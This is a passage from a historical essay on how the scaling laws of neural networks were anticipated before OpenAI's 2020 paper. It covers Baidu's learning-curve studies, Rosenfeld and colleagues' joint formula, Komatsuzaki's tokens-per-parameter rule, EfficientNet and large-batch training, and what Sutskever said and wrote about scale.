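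The language results matter most for a comparison with OpenAI's. Baidu trained its word models on 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word dataset, a standard collection of news text, and its character models on 0.01% to 4% of it, so both ranges cover a factor of 400. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues covered a somewhat wider range, a factor of about 1,000, and their largest dataset had some fifty times as many words as the largest one used for Baidu's word models. But they used a single network for their data law, so Baidu's measurement was more careful in one respect. The image result rests on a narrower range. The training sets ranged from one picture per class to 800, but the networks did no better than chance below about 25 pictures per class, so the power law covers a factor of only about thirty.

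The team also used the straight line to decide where to search harder. When their word models drifted above it at 10% of the dataset, and their character models at 2%, they took this as a sign of poor settings, tried larger batches and higher learning rates, and closed much of the gap. This makes the fit look better than it would have without the extra tuning, since researchers search less when a point is already on the line. But if the true curve had bent upwards at that point, no choice of settings would have brought the loss back down to the line.

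### The three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues sketched the full learning curve of a real task in three regions. In the small data region, the network has too few examples to do better than the best blind guess, so the curve is flat. For ImageNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, blind guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The ResNets stayed near that level on the smallest shards.

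The power-law region comes next. In this region, each additional example helps and the curve is straight on logarithmic axes. The curve then flattens again in the irreducible error region, because of uncertainty in the task itself or mistakes in the labels. The team confirmed on toy problems that this last region exists, but never reached it on a real task.

The two flat regions make extrapolation risky. Experiments that are too small can miss the power law altogether, and a forecast that extends too far can cross into the irreducible region with no sign of it in the earlier points.

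### Better networks shift the curve

Most surprisingly, the exponent hardly depended on the network's architecture. Doubling the depth of the word LSTMs from two layers to four raised their loss by about 1.5% at every size but did not change the exponent. The highway networks process text quite differently, but their curve was nearly identical to that of the LSTMs. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and a network with a different encoder and decoder had exponents within 1% of each other.

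The same held for the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates. The team trained character models with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, a method that adapts the size of each parameter's updates. The exponent was −0.0936 with SGD and −0.0954 with Adam, and Adam's curve was about 5% lower throughout. With a slope that shallow, lowering the loss by 5% through data alone takes about 1.7 times as much data, whether the dataset is small or large.

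If this were true of all improvements, each new architecture would be worth a fixed multiple of data, and a field could move along the curve only by using more data. The finding has held up for optimizers but not for the Transformer, the architecture that came to matter most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 nats above the irreducible part, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. The exponents differed between the LSTM and the Transformer, but not between Adam and SGD or between Transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017.

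The results do not directly contradict each other, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss against compute and the Baidu team measured it against data. The Baidu team also compared recurrent networks only with other recurrent networks. Still, a reader of the 2017 paper who assumed that every new design merely shifts the curve would have underestimated how much Transformers gain from scale.

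### What ten times the data costs

The number of parameters in the best network also grew as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was 0.69 for two-layer word LSTMs and for highway networks, 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs, and 0.57 for ResNets. For character models it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam, so the optimizer affected this exponent much more than it affected the slope of the learning curve.

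Suppose a word model has a loss of 3.4 nats per word, and its training set becomes ten times as large. The loss is multiplied by 10^−0.066, or 0.86, which brings it to about 2.9 nats. The probability the model gives the right word rises from about one in thirty to about one in eighteen. The best network for the larger dataset has 10^0.69, or about 4.9, times as many parameters. With ten times as many words to process, each pass over the data takes about 49 times as many operations, for a 14% lower loss.

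Hestness and colleagues saw this as a planning tool. A team can start with a target accuracy and work out how much data it needs, then how large a network, and then how much computing time, and so judge in advance whether the target is feasible.

The team also suggested that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets. Researchers at Bell Labs couldn't do this because their learning curves crossed. But if all curves for a task have the same slope, they never cross, and the architecture that does best on a small sample should also do best on a larger one. The sample must be large enough to lie in the power-law region, which the team admitted is hard to check. Some badly initialized networks did no better than guessing when trained on amounts of data from which other networks learned well.

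Hardware designers can use the curves to estimate how much a faster chip would reduce error by training a larger network on more data in the same time. Some techniques, such as arithmetic with fewer digits, speed up training but lose some accuracy. "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" points out that using the time saved for a larger training run can make up for this loss.

### Larger models in fewer steps

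Three of the nine authors, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, studied training time further in a short 2018 paper. *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too* aimed to disprove the belief that larger models must take longer to train. They widened character, word and speech networks step by step, kept the other settings the same, and counted the parameter updates each network needed to come within 1% of its lowest validation loss.

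Larger networks needed fewer steps. For a dataset of size D and a model of size M, the number was roughly proportional to

D^k1 / M^k2

where k1 and k2 depend on the data and the architecture. The cost of one step rises in proportion to M, so total operations vary as M^(1−k2). If k2 is close to 1, doubling the model halves the number of steps and leaves the total about the same. The effect wore off beyond a certain model size. In one character-model experiment, the larger networks even finished sooner on an existing GPU.

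At a fixed batch size, fewer steps also means fewer examples processed, so this was an early form of a result Kaplan and colleagues emphasized in 2020, that large models are more sample-efficient. Ardalani and colleagues believed they were the first to observe it. They expected model size and compute to grow even faster than datasets, because larger models would attract people who wanted faster training as well as those with more data. That forecast was closer to OpenAI's later result than to the group's own 2017 fits.

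Baidu's researchers asked how hardware designers could make each training step faster, and recommended better support for splitting a single model across several processors. They did not ask which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed total number of operations, which would have been the natural next question.

### Projections for language models

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos applied the planning method to five tasks. They took target accuracies from experts and from earlier estimates of irreducible error, then used the 2017 curves to calculate how much data, how large a network and how much computing time each target would require.

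For word models, they started from a loss of 3.37 nats per word, on a dataset of 768 million words, and aimed for 2.48. The required increase in data follows from the exponent:

(3.37 / 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100

With 100 times the data, a model needs 100^0.68, or about 23, times the parameters. The projected model would have 23.8 billion parameters and train on 77 billion words. For character models, the same method gave 971 times the data (3.4 trillion characters) and 456 times the parameters (146 billion, close to GPT-3's 175 billion).

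On one accelerator similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading chip of the time, a single pass over the data would take about 84 years for the word model and about 9,600 years for the character model, even with unlimited memory. The image and speech targets would need only about three months. A detailed plan for the word model would cut one pass to about a week by making the network more efficient and dividing the work among 2,048 accelerators.

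The projections are weakest at the largest scales. The targets for language were close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of the entropy of English, where the 2017 sketch shows the curve flattening, but the calculation uses a power law with no floor. The largest shard for character models was 4% of the dataset, so the projected 3.4 trillion characters were about 24,000 times more than the team had tested. The team also still treated LSTMs as the best word models, so they asked for hardware with more memory and larger caches to suit recurrent networks, which Transformers were already displacing.

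The paper was right about the direction, though. In 2019, it projected from a fitted curve that models would need tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How close Baidu came to the 2020 findings

By the end of 2017, Baidu had published evidence that the cross-entropy loss of neural language models falls as a power law in the amount of data, which it varied by a factor of 400. This part of the 2020 result would therefore have been known just as early without OpenAI's paper. Ignoring the minus sign, Baidu's exponent for character models trained with Adam was 0.095, the same as OpenAI's for tokens. This is probably a coincidence, since Baidu's word models gave 0.066.

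The Baidu team did not report a power law relating loss to model size. They trained networks of many sizes, but only to find the best one for each shard of the training data, and they never plotted loss against parameter count with data plentiful. They did plot learning curves for speech networks of several fixed sizes, and saw the small networks level off as the training data grew while the large ones kept improving. A joint formula for model size and data would have described all of these curves, but the team fitted only their lower edge, which is the loss of the best network at each data size.

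Anyone could have derived a scaling law for compute from Baidu's results in 2019. The 2019 paper includes a count of operations, which for the word and character models comes to about six per parameter for each word or character, the same rule that OpenAI used. Model size grows as D^0.69, where D is the dataset size, so one pass over the data takes operations in proportion to D^1.69. Loss falls as D^−0.066, and therefore as roughly the −0.039 power of compute. OpenAI's exponent was −0.050. The result would not have been the law that OpenAI found, because Baidu used the best network for each dataset and trained it until it stopped improving. A different network, stopped earlier, might have reached the same loss with less compute.

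For the same reason, the Baidu papers contain no rule for allocating computing time. The researchers treated it as a requirement for reaching a target accuracy, never as a fixed budget to divide.

The 2017 study also included no Transformers. Its largest network, a speech model, had 193 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest in OpenAI's study.

### Should data or model size grow faster?

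The Baidu and OpenAI results seem to contradict each other on how fast data must grow with model size. If the best model's size grows as D^0.69, then data has to grow as the 1.45 power of model size, so a model eight times larger needs about twenty times the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that data only has to grow as the 0.74 power of model size, so the same model needs about five times the data. They noted the disagreement in their related work section but did not explain it.

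Much of the difference comes from the questions each group asked. Hestness and colleagues fixed the dataset, set no limit on compute, and looked for the network with the lowest validation loss. Kaplan and colleagues fixed the network and asked how much data it needs before overfitting becomes smaller than the random variation between runs. They estimated about 22 billion tokens for a billion parameters. They also asked how to allocate a fixed compute budget, and under the resulting rule data grows even more slowly, by a factor of about 2.2 for a model eight times larger.

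In OpenAI's joint formula, the loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling towards a limit as the model grows, so Baidu's question about the best model size has no answer. Kaplan and colleagues expected this because they used dropout and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling, which limits the harm from an oversized model. In 2018, Ardalani and colleagues similarly found that, with early stopping, loss stayed almost flat once the network was large enough. When the curve is that flat, small differences in training can change the "best" size a lot, which may be why switching from SGD to Adam raised the exponent for character models from 0.78 to 0.92.

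Later work suggests that a best model size exists under some conditions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with a fixed amount of text and the standard training recipe, adding parameters eventually raises the validation loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the scaling formula and derives a best model size that approaches a finite limit as compute grows. Both papers study training that repeats the same data many times, which is closer to Baidu's experiments than to OpenAI's compute-efficient runs.

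The two groups also seem to have counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, while the formula in Baidu's 2019 paper includes them along with the output layer. For a two-layer LSTM with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a width of h units, that formula gives 16h² parameters in the recurrent layers and 20,000h in the embedding and output layers. Widening the network from 500 units to 1,000 quadruples the recurrent parameters but raises the total only from 14 million to 36 million, a factor of 2.6. By the 2017 fit, the wider network needs 3.9 times the data, so data grows much faster than the total parameter count but at almost the same rate as the recurrent count.

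This calculation assumes that the 2017 team counted as they did in 2019, and it cannot explain the character models, whose vocabulary of 98 symbols makes the tables tiny. For those models, data still grew as the 1.1 to 1.3 power of model size. Some of the remaining gap may come from the missing regularization, since large networks do worse without it, or from the team's difficulty training their largest ones. Kaplan and colleagues said they had not tuned regularization as they varied model and dataset size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of a later disagreement between OpenAI's and DeepMind's allocation rules to the same difference in counting, combined with the small scale of OpenAI's experiments.

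Someone could have turned Baidu's fits into a rule for dividing compute between model size and data by assuming a constant number of passes over the data. The best model size would then have grown as the 0.41 power of compute for word models and as the 0.44 to 0.48 power for character models. OpenAI's exponent was 0.73, and the one that replaced it in 2022 was 0.50. Baidu's exponents are closer to the 2022 value, perhaps partly by luck, since Baidu hadn't designed its experiments to measure this. A laboratory that relied on these exponents in 2019 would have planned smaller models than OpenAI did and trained them on more text.

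## Formulas joining model size and data size in 2019

Baidu's researchers had fitted only the lowest error at each training set size. In September 2019, the academic researchers Jonathan Rosenfeld, Amir Rosenfeld, Yonatan Belinkov and Nir Shavit published a formula that predicts a network's error from both its number of parameters and the size of its training set. The formula, which includes a power law in model size, appeared four months before OpenAI's.

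### A grid of sizes

Rosenfeld and colleagues used six image datasets and three text datasets. The largest image dataset was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. The others were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 60,000 small images each, and collections of about 5,600 textures, 10,000 aircraft and 13,300 stills of human actions. The text datasets were Penn Treebank, with about 900,000 words of news, and two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 (2 million words) and WikiText-103 (100 million). Rosenfeld and colleagues trained ResNets on the images, LSTMs on the two smaller text datasets, and Transformer-XL on WikiText-103.

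For each dataset, they took a standard network, made versions of it with different widths, and trained each version on the full dataset and on smaller samples of it. To change the width of a ResNet, they multiplied the number of channels in every layer by the same factor. Halving the width leaves about a quarter of the parameters, because a layer's weights connect each of its channels to each channel in the layer before.

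The team used one training recipe for each dataset. For example, every ImageNet network made 90 passes over its data with the same batch size and learning rates. Any difference in error therefore comes from model size or data size, but one recipe can't suit all sizes equally well, so the results may understate what some networks could do. The team listed this as a limitation and suspected that the settings could follow scaling rules of their own. They also tried making networks deeper instead of wider on CIFAR-10, and the formula fitted about equally well.

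### Building the formula

The team began with the conditions that any formula for such a surface should meet:

- A network with almost no parameters, or almost no data, does no better than guessing.
- With a fixed amount of data, enlarging the network lowers the error until it levels off, at a height that depends on the amount of data. The same holds with the roles of data and network exchanged.
- Some error remains however large both become.
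- The error changes smoothly in between.

A simple sum meets the middle two conditions:

u = a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c∞

Here n is the amount of training data and m is the number of parameters. The exponents α and β are positive numbers that set how fast each term shrinks, a and b set how large the terms are, and c∞ is the constant that remains however large n and m become. As in OpenAI's formula, letting either size grow without limit leaves a power law in the other, but here c∞ is added to it. Bell Labs used this form for data in 1993.

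The sum fails at very small sizes, where it grows without limit although no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. A second step corrects this:

error = ε0 · u / √(u² + η²)

The constant ε0 is the error from random guessing, and η sets where the transition from guessing to learning occurs. When u is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to ε0. When u is much smaller than η, the error is close to u multiplied by ε0/η, which is the simple sum rescaled. The paper uses a complex number for this step, and its magnitude is the expression above. Only the ratio of u to η matters, so a can be set to 1, which leaves five constants to fit for an image dataset.

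For ImageNet, the fitted values are α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c∞ = 3.63 and η = 18.5. They give sensible errors if n and m are fractions of the full dataset and the full network. At full size, u is 1 + 0.76 + 3.63 = 5.39, and the error is about 28%. Doubling the number of pictures or quadrupling the number of parameters lowers the error to 26%, and doing both lowers it to 24%. The formula doesn't allow an error below 19%, however large the dataset and network are.

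The loss from guessing is harder to define for language. A uniform guess over WikiText-103's 270,000 different words would have a loss of ln 270,000, or 12.5 nats, but even a tiny model can learn which words are common. The team therefore fitted ε0 as well and got 6.6 nats. They also used the same ε0 for a tiny model with plenty of text and a large model with almost none, and acknowledged that this simplification suits language less well than evenly divided image classes. In its literature review, Epoch AI prefers two formulas from 2022 for these transitions, but it uses the same sum of two power terms for the region between them. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study also used that sum, plus a constant.

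### Predicting large runs from small ones

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit many surfaces, so extrapolation was the more demanding test. For ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the constants using networks up to 1/16 of full size, trained on at most 1/8 of the data. They then predicted the error for all the larger combinations of model and data size. The predictions differed from the measured errors by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. These percentages are relative to the measured error, so if that error is 28%, a 4.5% difference is about 1.3 percentage points.

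The test was harder than it looks from the ratios alone. According to the constants fitted to the full grid, the best network available for the extrapolation got about 56% of pictures wrong, twice the error rate of the full-size network.

A similar test on WikiText-103 had a mean error of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%. These errors are much smaller than the ImageNet ones, but they are percentages of the total loss, and most of a language model's loss is a floor that scale cannot remove. The fitted constants give the full network a loss of about 3.54 nats per word, of which only 0.34 is above the floor. The standard deviation is about 0.06 nats, or nearly a fifth of the loss that scale could still remove.

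Extrapolation worked poorly on some of the small image sets, where networks trained on the small samples did little better than guessing. Baidu's team had warned of the same danger. On the set of human actions, the test error also rose slightly again for the largest networks while the training error did not. The team attributed this to overfitting. Their formula can't represent such a rise because its predicted error never increases with network size.

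### Different exponents, similar slopes

For WikiText-103, the exponents are 0.74 for data and 0.56 for model size, compared with OpenAI's 0.095 and 0.076. Much of this gap arises because OpenAI's formulas don't subtract the loss floor.

With the WikiText-103 constants, the formula gives the full-size network a loss of about 4.30 nats when it trains on an eighth of the text and 3.54 when it trains on all of it. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.094, almost exactly OpenAI's. The match is a coincidence, because the fitted curve's slope falls from about 0.14 at an eighth of the text to 0.05 at the full amount.

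The difference matters when extrapolating beyond the measurements. The WikiText-103 fit has a floor of about 3.2 nats, so even unlimited text and parameters would lower the loss by only 10%. Under OpenAI's data law, each tripling of the data lowers the loss by another 10%. A laboratory that took the 2019 constants literally would have seen little reason to build anything like GPT-3.

The floor in the 2019 formula came from one training recipe and one modest dataset, and the paper did not offer it as a limit for language models in general, so it would have been wrong to read it as one. This narrow basis is a reason not to treat the 2019 formula and OpenAI's as interchangeable. The 2019 paper had the structure of OpenAI's result, but not the wide range of measurements that made OpenAI's version encouraging.

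### An allocation rule, left unsolved

In their discussion section, Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out that the formula could save computing power. The number of operations needed for training is proportional to m·n if the number of passes over the data is fixed. Many combinations of m and n lead to the same error, so a researcher can find the one that needs the fewest operations by minimizing m·n while keeping n^−α + b·m^−β constant. The paper stated this problem without solving it, but the solution is short.

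Suppose someone increases the data by 1% and shrinks the network by 1%. The cost barely changes. The data term falls by about α% of its value, and the model term rises by about β% of its value. If the fall is larger than the rise, the swap reduces the error for free, and if it is smaller, the opposite swap does. The cheapest combination is therefore the one where the two balance:

α·n^−α = β·b·m^−β

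It follows that n grows in proportion to m^(β/α). Compute, C, is proportional to m·n and so to m^((α+β)/α). Turning this around gives the rule for model size:

m ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The data gets the rest and grows as C^(β/(α+β)). A larger α means that the data term shrinks quickly, so a small increase in data is enough and more of the budget can go into the network. The published exponents give these rules:

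| Dataset | α (data) | β (model size) | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.61 | C^0.55 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.74 | 0.56 | C^0.57 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.81 | 0.34 | C^0.70 |
| WikiText-2 | 1.01 | 0.22 | C^0.82 |

The two smallest text datasets give the most extreme values, which are probably the least reliable. For the two largest datasets, the exponent is closer to the 0.50 that DeepMind found in 2022 than to OpenAI's 0.73.

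OpenAI's joint formula gives nearly the same answer when treated the same way. In it, data grows as the 0.74 power of model size, so if compute, C, is proportional to the product of the two, model size grows as C^(1/1.74), or C^0.57. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.73 from their other formula, for training steps, which allowed them to stop each run early. Rosenfeld and colleagues had no such formula because they never varied the length of training.

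By September 2019, a reader could therefore use a few lines of algebra to derive a rule for dividing a budget between model size and data size, although the paper didn't give an exponent for it. The rule was narrower than OpenAI's because it applied only when every network makes the same number of passes over its data.

### The limits of an academic grid

The largest language model in the 2019 grid had 41 million parameters and trained on 100 million words. OpenAI's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, about 37 times as many, and OpenAI's full dataset had 16.2 billion words, about 160 times as many. All of WikiText-103 would be near the bottom of OpenAI's data range, which began at 22 million tokens.

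The range of model sizes for the Transformer may have been narrower than it looks. The paper's appendix mentions shrinking only the inner dimension of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. By a rough count, those layers hold about 27 million of the 41 million parameters, and the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, hold most of the rest. If nothing else shrank, the smallest network had about 13 million parameters and the range was only about threefold, compared with a millionfold range for OpenAI's model-size law.

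The experiments were roughly as large as a university group could afford. A single pass over WikiText-103 with the largest network takes about 0.0003 petaflop/s-days, so even a few hundred passes would be a tiny fraction of the 3,650 petaflop/s-days that GPT-3 used. The team showed that a joint formula fits nine datasets, which is broader than OpenAI's evidence in one respect, since OpenAI trained only on web text. But the experiments were too small to show that the formula holds at the sizes where a company would have to decide whether to spend millions of dollars.

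### Five tokens per parameter

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) had given a more explicit allocation rule three months earlier. Komatsuzaki, a mathematician at the Georgia Institute of Technology with a single GPU, argued that language models should see each piece of text only once. At the time, researchers commonly trained on the same text for ten or more passes (epochs). Because web text is cheap and training is expensive, he proposed collecting enough text to avoid repeats. He also proposed removing dropout and other defenses against overfitting, since without repeats they only slow training down.

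Komatsuzaki tested this with Transformers of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on the Billion Word dataset. One pass over a large sample reached the same loss 1.9 to 3.3 times faster than ten passes over a sample a tenth the size. Over the middle part of training, each network's loss followed a power law in the number of training steps, with an exponent of about −0.067. He noticed that this nearly matched Baidu's −0.066 for word models. The two exponents measure different things, because Baidu trained the best network for each dataset over many passes. But when no text repeats, the number of steps also measures the amount of data, so his curve is a kind of learning curve for a network of fixed size.

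He also saw that the Baidu study had left out the trade-off between a larger network and longer training. To measure it, he adjusted the three training curves for the compute used per step. A step of the largest network takes three times as much compute as a step of the middle one, and a step of the smallest takes 2.5 times less. The adjusted curves cross twice. The middle network is the best choice for any compute budget between 12,000 and 84,000 of its own steps, or 1.8 to 12.9 tokens per parameter. The smallest network is best only when trained on fewer than 11.5 tokens per parameter, and the largest only when trained on more than 1.5. The range common to all three is 1.8 to 11.5, with a geometric mean a little under 5, so he recommended about five tokens per parameter.

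If the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, model size and data size both grow as the square root of compute, as in DeepMind's 2022 rule. Komatsuzaki assumed a constant ratio without testing it, but his two crossings support it. Two networks do equally well at each crossing, so the best size is presumably about halfway between theirs on a logarithmic scale. That gives 28 million parameters at the first crossing and 76 million at the second, an increase of 2.7 times for seven times the compute, or an exponent of about 0.5. The ratio is about 4.6 tokens per parameter at the first crossing and 4.5 at the second.

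Two crossings are weak evidence, and his parameter counts include very large embedding tables because his vocabulary had about 800,000 words. The rule can still be applied to GPT-3's compute, where it gives a model of about 100 billion parameters trained on about 510 billion tokens. GPT-3 actually had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

He estimated that GPT-2 had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and thought that better choices might cut the cost of training such models by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues also favored larger models and shorter training, and they acknowledged parallels with his work. He was an outsider with one GPU, and he had argued for this change seven months before OpenAI's publication. But he had no law for model size and could only say that his results were very likely to hold for larger models.

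### Scaling image networks at Google

In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) at Google studied a related question about image networks, asking how best to divide extra operations per picture among more layers, wider layers and higher-resolution pictures. Increasing any one of these helped at first, but the gains soon became small, and accuracy leveled off at around 80% on ImageNet. Increasing all three together worked better.

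Tan and Le's EfficientNet method multiplies a network's depth by 1.2^φ, its width by 1.1^φ and its image resolution by 1.15^φ, where the user chooses φ to fit the available computation. The computation a network needs rises in proportion to its depth and to the square of both width and resolution. Raising φ by one therefore multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9, which they treat as a doubling. They found the three factors by trying combinations on a small network, where each trial took little computation, and reused them for seven larger ones. The largest reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with about 66 million parameters, matching an earlier network with 557 million.

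Tan and Le thus used small experiments to derive a working rule for dividing a compute budget. But the rule divides only the computation needed to process one image, among the network's depth, its width and the image resolution, and they fitted no formula for error. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that EfficientNets seem to follow an approximate power law between accuracy and model size. The published numbers support this only loosely. From 5.3 to 9.2 million parameters, the error falls from 22.9% to 19.9%, an exponent of about −0.25. From 9.2 to 66 million, it falls to 15.7%, an exponent of about −0.12, so the line on a log-log plot bends noticeably.

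The study may also have pointed readers away from OpenAI's result. Its lesson was that a network's proportions matter a great deal, and under its rule width grows only as about the square root of depth, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that width and depth should grow together in Transformers. Their simple law relating loss to the number of parameters also holds only if proportions hardly matter, because otherwise networks of the same size would have quite different losses.

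### A tool for correcting batch sizes

In December 2018, OpenAI published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), which it later used in its own scaling study. The paper examined how many examples a network should process between parameter updates. The training program uses these examples, called a batch, to estimate the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to move each parameter. A larger batch makes each update more useful because the estimate is less noisy. Once the estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch further only wastes computation.

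The change happens roughly where the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. McCandlish and colleagues defined a gradient noise scale, which in its simplest version is

(sum of the variances of the gradient's components) / (squared length of the gradient)

where the variances are those between single examples. They tested it on eight kinds of task, including image classification, language modeling and the computer game Dota 2. It predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, although that batch ranged from 20 examples to more than ten million.

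They also found a trade-off between time and computation. Let S be the number of updates needed to reach a given loss and E the number of examples processed, and let S_min and E_min be the smallest possible values of each. Then

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. For LSTM language models, the noise scale depended on the loss a model had reached but hardly at all on its size.

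Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 study and used this result to correct its measurements. Most of their runs used a batch of about 524,000 tokens, which was too large for some and too small for others. Their fit puts the critical batch at about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. A run that stopped at 4 nats therefore used about 2.9 times the least possible compute, and one that stopped at 3 nats about 1.5 times. The correction lowers the compute figures proportionally more for smaller runs than for larger ones, which flattens the line of loss against compute from an exponent of 0.057 to 0.050.

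Another laboratory could have found the compute law without the correction, since the uncorrected measurements already gave a power law with a similar exponent. The correction mattered more for OpenAI's allocation rule, which requires separating the number of updates from the batch size. But the method was public by the end of 2018, so other laboratories could have used it without the 2020 paper. McCandlish and colleagues also mention that another group had independently studied large batches at the same time.

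By the end of 2019, researchers had published some version of the data law, the model-size law, the joint formula and the allocation rule, though no single paper had all four. Nobody had published a fitted compute law for language models or tested any of the laws at OpenAI's scale.

| Part of the 2020 result | Baidu, 2017–2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Komatsuzaki | Tan and Le | McCandlish and colleagues |
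|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in data | Yes | Yes, with a floor | Partly: loss against steps on new text | No | No |
| Power law in model size | No | Yes, with a floor | No: three sizes, no fit | No fit | No |
| Joint formula | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Law in compute | Derivable | Derivable | Curves compared by cost, no fit | No | No, but a correction for batch size |
| Allocation rule | Derivable | Posed but not solved | Yes: five tokens per parameter | Only between depth, width and resolution | Only between time and computation |
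| Scope in language | Recurrent networks, up to about 770 million words | LSTMs and a Transformer, up to 41 million parameters | Transformers, 18 to 128 million parameters | None | LSTMs of several sizes |

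## What researchers in the laboratories say they believed

By the end of 2019 nobody had published a compute law for language models, but researchers may have known more than they published. Researchers from Baidu, OpenAI and Google have since said they believed in scale years before the 2020 paper. If they had also measured scaling curves, somebody else could have published them within months. But somebody would still have had to train the long series of models that Kaplan and colleagues trained if these researchers only had a feeling that bigger networks work better.

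Emails, talks and interviews from the period are better evidence than later recollections, because they preserve what people got wrong as well as what they got right. Recollections cover things that nobody wrote down, but the people recalling them know how scaling turned out, and most of them have benefited from its success.

### Big networks and labeled data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left the longest record of what he believed. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* describes two public talks that he and Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, gave when both worked at Google. Both men were confident that a large ten-layer network could match people at any perception task a person can do in a tenth of a second. They reasoned that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so the brain can carry out about ten steps in sequence in that time. Each layer of a network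 is also one step, so a large enough ten-layer network should be able to do whatever the brain does in a tenth of a second. With enough examples, training should find the right parameters.

This is an argument that a good enough network exists. It doesn't address how fast the error falls on the way to that network, so someone could accept all of it and not expect a power law. A footnote gives the account's only quantitative rule, which is that a network should have roughly as many parameters as there are training examples. Seung and colleagues had derived the same proportionality in 1992.

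Sutskever also spoke of an "oral tradition" in training deep networks, meaning tricks that practitioners passed on to each other and that were hard to find in papers. Much knowledge about large networks was evidently private, so it is at least plausible that somebody had seen a scaling curve and not bothered to publish it.

In an August 2015 interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that anyone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He said everybody already knew that the way to solve a problem was to get a lot of data and train a big network.

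But Sutskever was talking about supervised learning, where people have labeled every example with the right answer. He called unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, "mysterious", and said it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. Language models learn from unlabeled text, which researchers at the time usually counted as unsupervised learning. So his near-certainty in 2015 did not yet extend to the kind of training that the 2020 laws describe. He also thought the great open problem was how to do more with less data, which suggests he was not planning to train on the whole internet.

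The same limit appears in *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of slides used in a machine learning course at the University of Toronto in early 2018 and credited to Sutskever. According to the slides, "success is guaranteed" with a large enough network, enough labeled data and enough money for GPUs, but unsupervised learning is "still very hard". It isn't clear how old Sutskever's wording was by then. But lecturers were teaching this to students a few months before GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT series of large language models, so belief in scale for labeled data can't have been much of a secret.

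### Sutskever's emails to Musk

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles emails released through the lawsuit and in OpenAI's posts about it. OpenAI (2024) published three emails by Sutskever that are relevant to scale.

In February 2016, he told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that it was impossible to tell. Massive clusters were worth having, he wrote, but "they play a less important role" than the top people who produce the ideas.

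Sixteen months later, in June 2017, he said 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He attributed the change to new methods that let hundreds of processors work on a single experiment, which could be up to 100 times larger than one machine could handle in the same time. Previously, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once, which was no great advantage, so universities could keep up. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2 was already improving as the team added machines, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

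His email of July 2017 is the most ambitious. He wrote that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. He compared AI to physics, where no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works if the particle accelerator is too small. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he wanted it to have 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people in every area.

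Sutskever still listed several key ideas that were missing, such as how to get a system to apply what it has learned about one thing to another, so this was not the scaling hypothesis. In his account, hardware lets researchers run large experiments in seven to ten days, and researchers who can do that will find the right algorithm. He expected them to find it by letting agents compete with each other in simulation. His June update to Musk mentioned language only as something that such agents might invent among themselves, and the July email mentioned it only in a prediction of convincing chatbots. Neither message discussed training on text or included a scaling curve.

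Sutskever also predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing open theorem, and programs would consistently win programming competitions. None of that had happened by July 2020, though he was right that compute would matter enormously.

Sutskever was asking a funder for hardware, and OpenAI later chose these emails to show that its leaders, including Musk, had known in 2017 how much money the work would need. Both are reasons to discount the two 2017 emails a little. The February 2016 email, in which he ranks ideas above clusters, suits neither purpose, so it is probably the most reliable of the three.

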